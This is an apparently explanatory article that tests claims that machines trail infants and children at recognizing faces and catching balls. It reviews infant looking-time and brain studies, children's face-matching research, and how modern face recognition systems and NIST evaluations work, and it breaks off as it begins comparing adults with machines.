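# Machines compared with infants and children at recognizing faces and catching balls, and what the comparison says about machine intelligence

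## The claim that machines trail children, and how to test it

Most people can recognize a face or catch a ball without being able to say how they do it. People develop both skills early in life, and engineers have spent decades trying to build machines that can do the same. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that because machines recognize faces less well than infants and catch baseballs less well than children, machines must still be far from the intelligence of a human brain. The argument appears in many wordings and has no single author.

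The claim consists of two factual premises and an inference. Experiments can settle the premises, or at least narrow them down. The inference has to be examined separately, because a machine might catch badly and still match people at most other work, or catch well and be useless at everything else. Both the premises and the inference depend on what "less well" means, which the people who made the claim famous mostly did not define.

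### From Moravec's one-year-old to Brooks's tiny pictures

The best-known early version of this argument comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that computers could match adults fairly easily on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it would be difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox. *On logic and generative AI* (2024) quotes the passage at more length, including Moravec's recollection that in the early 1970s some creators of successful reasoning programs blamed the poor results in robotics on the intellect of the people who went into the field. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has refined seeing and moving for far longer than reasoning. Some critics dispute this.

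In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described how groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s. The best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. He judged this performance much worse than a six-month-old's. He also mentioned two Carnegie Mellon computers that played chess at grandmaster level but needed a person to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complex and unreliable.

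The psychologist Steven Pinker applied the claim to faces in his 1994 book *The Language Instinct*. He listed four things that any four-year-old can do (recognize a face, lift a pencil, walk across a room, answer a question) and ranked them among the hardest problems engineers have taken on. He summarized 35 years of AI research as showing that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". *How the Mind Works* (2001), the text of a lecture he gave in 1999, repeats the face example alongside picking up an object. Machines have progressed unevenly on the 1994 list. Chatbots now routinely answer the kind of question that Pinker thought would stump a machine, such as whether zebras wear underwear, so success at one item evidently does not guarantee success at the others.

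The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the most specific claim about faces in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018). He wrote that people effortlessly recognize someone from a picture less than 32 pixels on a side, often even when the person in it is younger than when they first met. He added that people were still better than programs at recognizing faces, but he gave no measurements. His comparison dates from 2018, so it needs checking against the systems of 2026.

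Brooks has also used children's abilities at particular ages as research targets. The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, from around 2005, reports that he wanted robots with the dexterity of a six-year-old and the object recognition of a toddler. His *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, from 2018, keeps both goals, sets the toddler's age at two, and adds the language understanding of a four-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old.

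*To study the phenomenon of the Moravec's Paradox* (2010), a minor paper, comes close to pairing faces with balls. It lists facial recognition and hand-eye coordination together as everyday activities that people wrongly expect to be easy for machines. Other versions of the claim don't mention a particular skill. Smithsonian magazine's *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?* is about problems that four-year-olds solve easily, and an article in Scientific American says that computers learn less well than a five-year-old.

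The child in these statements is anywhere from six months to eight years old, depending on the skill. That is reasonable enough, since a six-month-old cannot catch a baseball, but it means that machines are never compared with one particular child. They are compared with an infant on faces and an older child on balls, which gives the sharpest contrast each time.

In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. People recognize a friend's face in well under a second, so Ng's rule and Pinker's list lead to opposite forecasts for the same skill. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who quotes the rule in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), thinks Ng vastly underestimated the complexity of unconscious perception. In her view, speed is a poor guide to difficulty because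 people are mostly unaware of the work their own brains do.

### What counts as recognizing and catching

"Recognizing a face" covers two tasks. Face verification means deciding whether two images show the same person, as a border officer does with a traveller and a passport. Face identification means searching a gallery of known people for the one shown, which gets harder as the gallery grows. Suppose a program wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in every 100,000. It will rarely make that mistake at a border gate, where it compares each traveller with one passport. But if it searches a gallery of a million people for someone who is not in the gallery, it will return about ten false matches.

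It also matters whether the face is familiar, meaning the person has seen it often and in many conditions, or unfamiliar, meaning they have seen it once or in a few images. If Brooks's tiny picture shows a friend, the task is to identify a familiar face, whereas a passport check requires verifying an unfamiliar one. Skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other, so "people are very good at faces" could be true of familiar faces but not of unfamiliar ones.

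Infants are also hard to compare with machines because they do neither task on request. Researchers infer what infants can tell apart from where and how long they look (the looking-time method). A report that infants recognize a face may therefore mean only that they looked longer at one picture than at another, which demonstrates much less than picking a person out of a gallery of faces would.

The central term for ball catching is interception, which means bringing the hand or body to the place where a moving object will be at the moment it arrives. A ball travelling at 10 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, so a hand in the right place still misses if it closes slightly late. Catching also requires a grasp, so a hand that meets the ball but lets it bounce out has intercepted it without catching it.

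### Five claims packed into one

Someone who says that machines are worse than children at one of these skills could mean any of the following:

- The machine is less accurate. It makes more mistakes on the same test.
- The machine works under fewer conditions, for instance only in good light, or only with equipment that people have installed around it.
- The machine needs more training to reach the same level.
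- The machine has a worse body: slower joints, a clumsier hand, poorer sensors.
- The machine cannot carry the skill over to new tasks.

A machine can be ahead on one of these and behind on another. A program that checks passport photographs might make fewer errors than border officers do on sharp, front-facing pictures of strangers, and so be ahead on accuracy. But if the program and one of the officers were shown a blurred snapshot of a woman who has worked beside that officer for years, the officer may well name her at once while the program returns nothing useful. The program may also have needed millions of photographs to reach its accuracy.

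As a hypothetical example, suppose a robot arm in a laboratory catches nine out of ten balls from a throwing machine, and a ten-year-old catches seven. The robot wins, but it relies on motion capture, in which fixed cameras on the walls measure the ball's position and send it to the arm. In a park, without those cameras, the robot catches nothing, while the child still catches most of the balls and has a fair chance of catching a frisbee. The chess computers Moravec wrote about were a real example of the same limitation, since they chose moves at grandmaster level but had no means of seeing the board.

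Brooks makes a similar complaint about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Lee looked at the board himself, while people entered the moves for AlphaGo, placed its stones, managed its software and restarted it when necessary. Brooks repeats a remark that Lee had the support of a cup of coffee and AlphaGo that of 200 engineers. This help doesn't make AlphaGo's moves any weaker, but the program relied on it to play at all.

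How much training a child needs compared with a machine depends on what one counts. Brooks counts examples, and says that a two-year-old who has seen a single giraffe, or a single drawing of one, will recognize giraffes from then on. Measured by raw input, the child's training looks much larger. *On logic and generative AI* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes have reached the child's visual cortex in that time, or roughly 17 million bytes per second. The two counts are compatible, since the child who learns from one giraffe has also spent two years looking at everything else.

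The body is the easiest of the five to mistake for something else. A robot that drops things may have a bad hand, or a good hand under bad control. Brooks separates the two by considering people who use a reach grabber, a plastic stick with two fingers and a trigger. In his opinion in 2018, anyone who had used one was more dexterous with it than any robot hand in history, although the grabber has only one grasping motion and no sense of touch. If he was right, the shortfall then lay mostly in perception and control. His observation was informal, and he reported no scores.

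Brooks uses chairs as his example for new tasks. A two-year-old can tell that an oddly shaped object is meant as a chair, and can also decide that a rock will do as a seat. A program that correctly labels photographs of chairs may lack the second ability.

### Performance, competence and a fair test

A machine that clearly loses on one of the five may lack the ability, or something about the test may have gotten in the way. Psychologists who study infants have long dealt with the same problem, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, proposes borrowing their solution, which is to distinguish competence from performance. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested, which can fall short of competence for superficial reasons.

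Babies may expect objects to fall and still drop their favourite toys, because they have poor control of their hands. When experimenters showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated with nothing under it, the infants looked longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them. Firestone concludes that they already knew about gravity.

A more careful test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tract might be the reason. So researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it safer to say that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

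Firestone calls a comparison species-fair if it accounts for such obstacles. Such a comparison gives people and machines the same limits on input, time, training and response, or adapts the test to each where the same limits make no sense. He draws three requirements from experiments on image recognition.

A fair test places the same limits on machines and people. Researchers can make a neural network (a program that learns from examples, here to label pictures) mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for anyone to see. These errors don't prove that networks process images in an alien way, because a network receives the exact pixel values of the file, whereas a person looks at a screen through an eye that loses fine detail. Elsayed and colleagues placed a model of the human retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that still caused errors. The changes they found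 were visible. For example, a cat that the networks labelled a dog had gained doglike features, and people who saw it only briefly also called it a dog.

One way to make the comparison fairer is to limit people in the same way as machines. Some networks confidently label an image of patterned noise as a crossword puzzle. A person would describe grey bars on a swirling background, but the network has to pick from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, the participants agreed with the networks' labels more often than chance would predict.

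A fair comparison fits the task to both people and machines. Ullman and colleagues found that people recognize an object from a small cropped patch almost perfectly until the patch shrinks past a critical size, and then fail abruptly, while networks got worse gradually. But those patches came from experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues derived new patches from the networks' own responses, the networks failed abruptly too. A study of infants, described by Neuroscience News in *Infants Outperform AI in "Commonsense Psychology"*, adapts infants' longer looks at unexpected events into a "surprise" test that researchers can also apply to AI.

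Some differences remain despite all this. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Differences in eyesight could not explain the gap, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. Firestone accepts this as a deep difference, but only for networks of that design, and the experiment dates from 2018.

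Firestone also gives an example of what happens when researchers skip these precautions. A scoring scheme called Brain-Score rates how brain-like vision programs are by how closely they match human behaviour and brain activity. He remarks that a small child would almost certainly get a low score for behaviour, despite having a human brain.

Brooks also wants to judge machines by competence, but he means general ability, as informed people would judge it after long experience with both the machine and children of the right age. Firestone worries that a low score can hide an ability, whereas Brooks worries that a high score can suggest abilities the machine lacks. In 1961, a program by James Slagle outperformed MIT undergraduates on a calculus exam but could do hardly anything else that an undergraduate can. The exam was designed for people, so a person who passes it probably understands the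 subject around it, but the same score doesn't support that conclusion about a machine. Both errors are possible in tests of face recognition and ball catching.

Firestone's approach is easy to apply to faces because his cases already concern vision. Researchers can show people a single cropped photograph of a stranger, which is often all that a program gets, or restrict a program to the blurred and partial views that an infant has. Catching is harder to adapt because controlling the hand is a large part of the skill. The gravity experiments were designed to work around infants' clumsy hands, but a catching test that did the same would measure only the judgement of where the ball is going. Moving the cameras from the walls to the robot's head makes the contest fairer while still testing the whole skill. So does having the person use a reach grabber, which limits people like machines by giving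 them a hand like the robot's. Any advantage the person still has must then come from something other than the fingers.

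## What infants and children can do with faces

Most evidence on infants and faces comes from the looking-time method, though researchers sometimes also record brain activity. Older children can take tests more like those for adults.

### How the looking-time method works

In the simplest version of the looking-time method, an experimenter shows a baby two faces side by side, films the baby's eyes and adds up how long the baby looks at each face. The experimenter then swaps the faces, because some babies favour one side. If a group of babies looks longer on average at the same face, whichever side it is on, they can tell the two apart.

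A version called visual paired comparison also tests memory. The baby looks at one face for a while and then sees it next to a new one. Babies who have tired of the first face usually turn to the new one, which they could not do consistently without remembering something about the first.

Bartrip, Morton and de Schonen (2001), in *Responses to mother's face in 3-week to 5-month-old infants*, explain that very young infants tend to look at what is familiar, while longer exposure tends to shift their interest towards what is new. During that shift, a baby may look equally at a familiar face and a new one and still see the difference. The lack of a preference is therefore only weak evidence that infants cannot tell two faces apart. A consistent preference is good evidence that they can, though not that they could find either face in a crowd.

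### Newborns follow face-like patterns

Babies respond to faces within minutes of birth. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, tested 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes who had not yet seen a real face. The babies turned their eyes and heads more to follow a moving face pattern than a blank or either of two scrambled faces.

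Psychologists largely ignored this result until Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues set out to repeat it in two maternity hospitals (*Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, 1991). Morton and Johnson describe one of the experiments in detail in *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (1991). Each of 24 newborns, on average 37 minutes old, lay on an experimenter's lap under a large protractor while she moved a white, head-shaped board slowly along the arc. The boards looked identical from behind, so she did not know which pattern the baby was seeing. On average, the babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, a scrambled face through 40 and a blank through 21, so the presence of features made more difference than their arrangement.

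An earlier attempt at replication, by Maurer and Young in 1983, only partly succeeded. Newborns' eyes followed a face further than a severely scrambled one, but no further than a moderately scrambled one, and their head turns did not differ.

The preference changes over the next few months. When Johnson and Morton's group showed still pictures to older infants, the 14 five-week-olds looked about equally long at a face and at three other arrangements of features or blobs. The 15 ten-week-olds looked longest at the face. At 19 weeks, 12 of 15 infants looked at the face less than at any of the other pictures.

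Morton and Johnson explain this pattern with two mechanisms. CONSPEC is inborn and draws a newborn's attention to anything with roughly the layout of a face. CONLERN learns what other people look like, and starts to affect where infants look at about two months of age. On this account, newborns are detecting faces, which requires noticing that a face is present but not knowing whose it is. According to *Face detection mechanisms*, newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face also prefer face-like patterns.

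### The mother's face

Pascalis, de Schonen and colleagues (1995), in *Mother's face recognition by neonates*, found that four-day-old babies looked longer at their mother than at a stranger when sight was their only cue. The babies sat in a chair with no adult touching them, and the stranger had a similar complexion, hair colour and hairstyle to the mother's. The preference disappeared when both women wore headscarves. The newborns had evidently learned something about their mother's whole head, including her hairline, but could not yet pick her out by her eyes, nose and mouth alone.

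Sight alone may not be enough for newborns to learn to prefer their mother's face. In *The role of the mother's voice in developing mother's face preference*, newborns who had not heard their mother's voice since birth showed no preference for her face.

Bartrip and colleagues studied the scarf effect in 77 older infants, aged 19 to 155 days. The mother and a stranger put their heads through two openings in a black screen and looked at the baby with a neutral expression for 20 seconds, then swapped places and repeated this. The babies saw both women with their faces fully visible, with scarves over their hair, and with masks that left only the hair and jawline showing.

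| Age | What the infants did |
|---|---|
| 19–25 days | Looked somewhat longer at the mother's full face, just short of statistical significance; no reliable preference with scarves |
| 35–40 days | Looked longer at the mother even with scarves |
| 115–125 days | First looked longer at the mother with masks |
| 145–155 days | Looked longer at the stranger's full face |

The step at 35 to 40 days matters most because adults also rely mainly on the inner features of a face once they know a person well. However, the statistical evidence for it is weak. Each age group had only 11 to 15 infants, and Bartrip and colleagues made 18 comparisons (six ages under three conditions) at the 5% level, so chance alone would produce about one false positive. They also did little to match the strangers to the mothers, and they say their age estimates are at the optimistic end.

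If the result holds, the infants did this with very poor eyesight. At four weeks, an infant cannot see detail much finer than one dark and one light stripe for every two degrees of view (half a cycle per degree). A head 15 centimetres wide and 50 centimetres away spans about 17 degrees, so eight or nine such pairs of stripes fit across it. That is roughly the detail in a picture 17 pixels wide, about half the size Brooks gave for the tiny pictures in which adults recognize people.

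The same experiment shows the problem with treating a baby's gaze as an answer. With faces fully visible, 43 of the 77 infants looked longer at their mother and 34 looked longer at the stranger. Scoring only the longer looks at the mother as correct would give 56%, barely better than chance, but would be unfair to the older infants, who were probably drawn to the new face because they knew their mother's. Looking times therefore don't yield an error rate to compare with a machine's. They are evidence about the average of a group, and an individual baby may look at the stranger because she is new, because she is interesting or for no reason at all.

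Brain recordings avoid some of this ambiguity. *Five-month-old infants can identify the face of their mother* (Hedrih, 2022) reports on a study that used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Five-month-olds' brains responded specifically to their mother's face when researchers briefly showed them pictures of her, but only under certain conditions.

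### Telling strangers apart

A mother's face is the easiest for a baby to learn because the baby sees it constantly, but infants can also learn a stranger's face in the laboratory. In a 1998 experiment that Bartrip and colleagues describe, Pascalis and others showed three-month-olds several views of one unfamiliar face. They then paired a new view of that face with a new face in the same pose, and the infants recognized the one they had learned. This is closer to what people ordinarily mean by recognition than the newborn studies are, because the test picture was new to the infants and they could not have succeeded by remembering a single picture.

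In *Is face processing species-specific during the first year of life?*, Pascalis, de Haan and Nelson (2002) used visual paired comparison to test six-month-olds, nine-month-olds and adults on human and monkey faces. The six-month-olds told individuals of both species apart, while the nine-month-olds and adults showed evidence of doing so only with humans.

Pascalis and colleagues compared this with speech. Between six and ten months, infants get better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language and worse at distinguishing those of foreign languages, a change psychologists call perceptual narrowing. The comparison suggests that the faces infants see determine which differences between faces they keep noticing.

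Later work supports the role of experience but suggests that the loss is less final. Heron-Delaney and colleagues (2011) describe earlier evidence that training near the end of this period can preserve infants' ability to distinguish members of other species. To test whether practice would have the same effect across human groups, they gave Caucasian infants picture books of Chinese faces to look at between the ages of six and nine months. According to the paper's title, *Perceptual Training Prevents the Emergence of the Other Race Effect during Infancy*, it did. In *Perceptual Specialization and Configural Face Processing in Infancy*, researchers changed the arrangement of features within upright faces. Nine-month-olds responded to the change in monkey faces as well as human ones, which suggests that they had not lost the ability altogether.

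Six-month-olds can tell monkeys apart, probably because their face perception has not yet specialized. This sometimes surprises people who assume that perception only improves with age. Infants don't need to distinguish monkeys at six months, and those who stop doing so are becoming better adapted to the faces they actually meet.

### How much practice infants get

Infants have spent many hours around faces by the time researchers test them. *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life* (Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith, 2015) measured this exposure using small cameras attached to the hats of 22 infants aged 1 to 11 months. Parents recorded an average of 4.5 usable hours of ordinary life per infant. People then checked one frame from every five seconds of video for faces, 72,150 frames in all.

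For the youngest infants, a face was in front of the camera for nearly 15 minutes of every hour. For the oldest, the figure was about 5 minutes. Jayaraman and colleagues combined these shares with published norms for how long infants are awake:

| Age | Hours awake since birth | Hours with a face in view | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 800 | about 210 | 26% |
| 11 months | about 3,100 | about 620 | 20% |

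In those hours, infants mostly practiced on a few people, seen repeatedly, close up and from the front. Coders could identify an average of 8.2 people in each infant's recordings, with a range from 2 to 20, where they stopped counting. The three most frequent faces accounted for most of the time that faces were in view, particularly for younger infants. Most of the faces that the youngest infants saw were less than two feet away, close enough to suit their eyesight, and more than half of all faces showed both eyes.

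The estimates come from a narrow sample. All the families were middle-class and lived in one county in Indiana, and none of the infants regularly attended a daycare centre. Parents made 84% of the recordings at home, where few strangers appear. Other studies give a similar picture. *Face Processing in Early Development*, a systematic review, reports that three-month-olds spend 21% of their day with faces, most often the primary caregiver's. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Babies Have That Computers Don't?* describes a larger project that collected nearly 500 hours of video from more than 100 babies. In that video, hands and objects increasingly replaced faces as the babies approached their first birthday.

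Head cameras can also record faces that the baby isn't looking at. Head-mounted eye trackers measure where in the scene the baby looks. *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science* reports that eye-tracking studies find only 2% to 12% of children's visual attention on faces. Those studies often last minutes and take place in a laboratory with toys around, so their figures don't contradict the ones from head cameras. But 620 hours is an estimate of how long an infant could see faces, and the infant may spend much less time studying them.

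### Face areas in the infant brain

In adults, the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, responds more strongly to faces than to other things. Researchers have tried to find out when this selectivity begins, because an early start would suggest that babies are born prepared for faces. According to *Fusiform face area development correlates with development in higher-order social brain regions* (2026), the area appears to be face-selective by two months, with no visible change between two and nine months. Its selectivity then increases during childhood, mainly because the area responds less to other things.

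*Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old* (Rekow, Arya and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier EEG findings in infants under four months as mixed, especially when pictures appear briefly. The team's method shows infants six pictures a second, and every sixth picture is a face. If the brain distinguishes faces from the other pictures, its activity will contain a rhythm of one beat per second. The team made the faces larger and brighter to see whether younger infants would produce that rhythm.

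The largest recent imaging study of awake infants left out faces because people may have special mechanisms for them. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned two-month-olds while they looked at pictures from 12 everyday categories, and obtained usable data from 101 of them. Patterns of activity in the infants' visual cortex already differed between the categories, including between living and non-living things, a distinction that does not appear in infants' looking behaviour until about ten months. The result still matters for faces because it shows that an infant's brain can register a distinction months before it affects where the infant looks, so looking-time studies may underestimate what infants can distinguish.

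None of this shows how much is inborn, since a two-month-old has already seen faces for well over a hundred hours. Experiments on monkeys can separate inborn ability from the effects of experience. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes work in which researchers raised macaques for a year without letting them see any faces, wearing masks while caring for them. The monkeys did not develop face-selective areas, although areas for hands, bodies and scenes formed normally. Even after the monkeys later saw faces, their face-selective areas never became as strong as those of other monkeys. Some human evidence also suggests that early experience matters. Jayaraman and colleagues cite studies of people who had cataracts removed in early infancy and who, as adults, were still worse at using the spatial relations among the features of a face.

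A face-selective brain area responds to faces as a category, so it could be fully active in an infant who cannot recognize individual people or tell one stranger from another.

### Children, teachers and strangers

Older children can follow instructions, so researchers can count their mistakes. Children make many mistakes with unfamiliar faces. They get much better at matching photographs between the ages of 4 and 11, even when the pictures stay in view and they don't have to rely on memory. At 14, they still make more errors than adults when remembering faces from a set.

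In *Recognizing the Face of Johnny, Suzy, and Me*, Mondloch gave four-year-olds a storybook with several views of two children. Two weeks later, the four-year-olds played a computer game in which they had to recognize those two faces, and their own, from the spacing between the features. They performed at chance on all three. The game removed most of the cues that children normally use, so the result doesn't mean that a four-year-old can't recognize herself in a mirror. It does mean that her ability depends on those cues, and that the sensitivity to spacing reported in some infant studies had not given her a general skill by the age of four.

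Adults set a lower standard than one might expect, because they often fail to match different photographs of an unfamiliar face. In *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) gave people 40 everyday photographs and asked them to make one pile for each person shown. The photographs showed only two people, but participants who did not know them often made eight or more piles. Bower's *Same face, different person* reports that viewers, by contrast, recognize a celebrity as the same person across photographs despite changes in lighting and expression.

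This familiar-face advantage is large, but its size depends partly on the instructions. Adults sort strangers' photographs very accurately if someone tells them at the start how many people the photographs show. This suggests that their main difficulty is seeing that two different-looking pictures show the same person, rather than telling the two strangers apart. In a verification system, missing such a match would count as a false non-match (rejecting a pair that matches). Knowing someone well seems to consist largely of knowing how much that person's appearance can vary.

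Children learn to recognize people they know long before they are good at recognizing strangers. Laurence and Mondloch (2016), in *That's my teacher! Children's ability to recognize personally familiar and unfamiliar faces*, asked children aged 4 to 12 to find all the pictures of one person in a set of varied photographs. Children were perfect or nearly perfect with familiar people by the age of six, but were still improving with strangers at the oldest ages tested. Younger children had trouble even with familiar people. According to a Brock University summary of Laurence's research, the youngest sometimes mistook photographs of their own teacher for pictures of different people.

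That result bears directly on Pinker's list, which includes recognizing a face among the things any four-year-old can do. In daily life, a four-year-old recognizes her teacher with the help of the teacher's voice, the classroom and the fact that few other adults are likely to be there. Photographs shown on their own lack those cues, and children need to be slightly older than four to recognize faces without them.

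### What infants' recognition amounts to

Infants come closest to face verification, one of the two tasks that face recognition systems perform, but only to an easy form of it. They can tell a face they know from one they don't, and by three months they can do so across different views of a face they have only just learned. The task is easy because infants usually choose between only two faces, and in the mother experiments one of these belongs to a person the infant sees for hours every day.

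No comparable evidence shows that infants can identify a face in a large gallery. Infants mostly see the same few people, so they have little use for that skill. The looking-time method could not easily test it either, because babies will not look at that many faces. Saying that machines recognize faces "less well than infants" therefore means comparing a measured error rate with a group average that is not an error rate. A six-year-old sorting photographs of her teacher would be much harder for a machine to beat on accuracy.

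Infants compare better with machines on the amount of training they need. A five-week-old has been awake for a few hundred hours and has seen very few people, about as clearly as in a picture 17 pixels wide. If such an infant can pick out her mother's face under a headscarf, her achievement is learning to do so from so little experience.

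## Face recognition systems measured against people

A face recognition system's strengths are almost the opposite of a five-week-old's. It can compare the faces of people it has not been trained on, often from a single photograph of each, but only after training on hundreds of thousands or millions of other photographs. Nearly all tests of these systems use strangers' faces, the kind adults find hardest.

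### From photograph to decision

A system first takes in a reference photograph of each person, a stage called enrolment. Later, it compares new photographs with what it has stored. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, describe the usual steps:

1. A detector finds the face in the picture and marks the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth.
2. The program aligns the face, moving and scaling it so that these features fall in standard places, and crops the picture tightly. Many current systems use a crop of 112 by 112 pixels.
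3. A neural network turns the crop into an embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the face from then on.
4. The program compares the new embedding with a stored one and produces a similarity score.
5. If the score is above a threshold, the program reports a match.

A common score is cosine similarity. Each embedding can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, the system would accept a pair that scored 0.55 and reject one that scored 0.3.

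Commercial developers use their own scales, so a score means little until someone has checked how often photographs of two different people score as high. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs large independent tests of these systems, and Grother (2026), who works there, shows the problem in *Face Recognition* with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One program from 2024 gave the pair a score of 6,803.72, and one from 2025 gave it 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score as high. Two programs from 2014 failed to match the photographs. On one of them, 48% of pairs of different people would have scored at least as high as the Lennon pair.

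The owner of the system chooses the threshold. Raising it lowers the false match rate (the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts) but increases the false non-match rate (the share of same-person pairs that it rejects). A false non-match on a phone is only an annoyance, but a false match in a police search can lead to the arrest of the wrong person.

### How the network learns to separate people

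The network has to work on people who were not in its training photographs, so it isn't enough for it to memorize the ones who were. It needs to place any two pictures of one person close together and pictures of different people far apart. A widely used way to train it, called ArcFace, treats each person in the training set as a class with its own direction in the embedding space. For a training photograph, let θ be the angle between its embedding and the direction of the correct person, and θ<sub>j</sub> the angle to the direction of another person j. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

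L = −log [ A / (A + B) ]

where A = exp(s · cos(θ + m)), and B is the sum of exp(s · cos θ<sub>j</sub>) over all the other people. The number s sets the scale. The number m is the margin, an extra angle that the formula adds only for the correct person.

Suppose a photograph lies 40 degrees from the correct person's direction and 60 degrees from the nearest wrong one. Without a margin, the correct person scores higher, since cos 40° is 0.77 and cos 60° is 0.5. With a margin of 30 degrees, the correct person's score drops to cos 70°, or 0.34, so training keeps adjusting the network. If the wrong person's direction stayed fixed, the photograph would have to come within 30 degrees of the correct direction for the correct person to score higher. Over millions of photographs, this packs each person's pictures tightly together and leaves gaps between people. The gaps also help with people who weren't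 in the training photographs, because a new face is less likely to land close to someone else's.

Kim and colleagues point out that the resulting embedding mixes everything visible in the picture, including scars, expression and age, so engineers can't easily tell which features led to a match.

The photographs come mostly from the web. Kim and colleagues list the main public training sets, with the best reported result for a system trained on each, using the IJB-C benchmark. The result is the share of same-person pairs that a system accepts while wrongly accepting one in 10,000 pairs of strangers.

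| Training set | Photographs | People | Same-person pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (2014) | 0.5 million | 10,000 | 89.84% |
| WebFace4M (2021) | 4.2 million | 200,000 | 96.03% |
| WebFace12M (2021) | 12 million | 600,000 | 97.82% |
| WebFace42M (2021) | 42 million | 2 million | 97.99% |

More data has clearly helped, although the networks and loss functions also differ between the rows. The last step more than tripled the number of photographs but reduced the misses only from 2.18% to 2.01%. Programs assigned many of the names in these sets, so some labels are wrong. Many of the people shown never agreed to take part, and two well-known sets, MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2, have been withdrawn for lack of consent.

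Once trained, a network needs little hardware. According to Kim and colleagues, a common design with about 44 million adjustable numbers can process more than 1,400 face images per second on a consumer graphics card, not counting the time needed to detect and align the faces.

### One comparison or ten million

A false match rate that is excellent for a border gate can be useless for searching a large gallery. Suppose that the police search a gallery of ten million people for someone who isn't in it, using a system that wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in a million. The expected number of false candidates is

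10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10

per search, and the chance of getting none at all is about 1 in 22,000. To bring the average down to one false candidate per hundred searches, the false match rate would have to be one in a billion. A threshold that strict would also reject more photographs of people who really are in the gallery.

This arithmetic assumes that a search is simply a long series of independent one-to-one comparisons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that some identification programs work differently, so their error rates need separate measurement. (FRTE stands for Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, the current name of NIST's test programme.)

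Many police searches avoid the problem in another way, by using an investigation mode that Grother describes. The threshold is zero, so the program always returns its highest-scoring candidates, and a person reviews them. In "lights out" mode, the program decides alone and needs a high threshold. When a newspaper reports that a system "found" someone, the mode matters, because in investigation mode the program would have returned a list of names whether or not the person was in the gallery.

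### NIST's error rates

NIST keeps its test photographs secret, so developers can't train on them. In its one-to-one test, the default false match rate is one in a million, meaning that an algorithm accepts one in a million pairs of photographs of different people as a match. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports on the March 2026 edition, which covered more than 350 algorithms. Iris ID, a newcomer, had its best result in comparing photographs taken at a border with earlier border photographs of the same people. It wrongly rejected 1.08% of same-person pairs and came 112th, so more than a hundred algorithms had lower error rates at the same false match rate.

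One-to-many tests usually measure how often the system fails to return the right person. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that in February 2023 the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of mugshots in a test with 12 million people, a miss rate of 0.12%. Kim and colleagues report a similar 0.13% for the best systems in 2025. They say the search used visa and border photographs in a gallery of 12.4 million, but NIST (2021) describes its 12-million gallery as mugshots and its visa searches as a separate test, so the image type is uncertain. These miss rates can't be compared directly with the one-to-one figure because they depend on gallery size and on how many false candidates the threshold allows.

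The latest one-to-many results are from August 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says it came first in every type of mugshot search, including the one with 12 million people, and in searches with visa and border photographs. NIST ran the test, but this is the company's own account of its ranking. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. ROC, an American developer, says its program searches a gallery of 12 million people in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware.

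For photographs like these, Grother says that a search with a recent, leading algorithm will succeed 100% of the time if the person is in the gallery, the enrolled picture isn't too old, and the new picture is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. He adds that twins, covered faces, attacks and demographic differences still cause trouble. A passport office is much more likely to meet his conditions than a street at night.

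### Adults and machines on the same photographs

Machines were better than ordinary people at recognizing faces in easy pictures before the current generation of neural networks existed. Kim and colleagues cite research from 2007 in which algorithms outperformed the average person on simpler pairs of faces, and research from 2010 in which one algorithm was more accurate than thousands of customs inspectors at easy comparisons.

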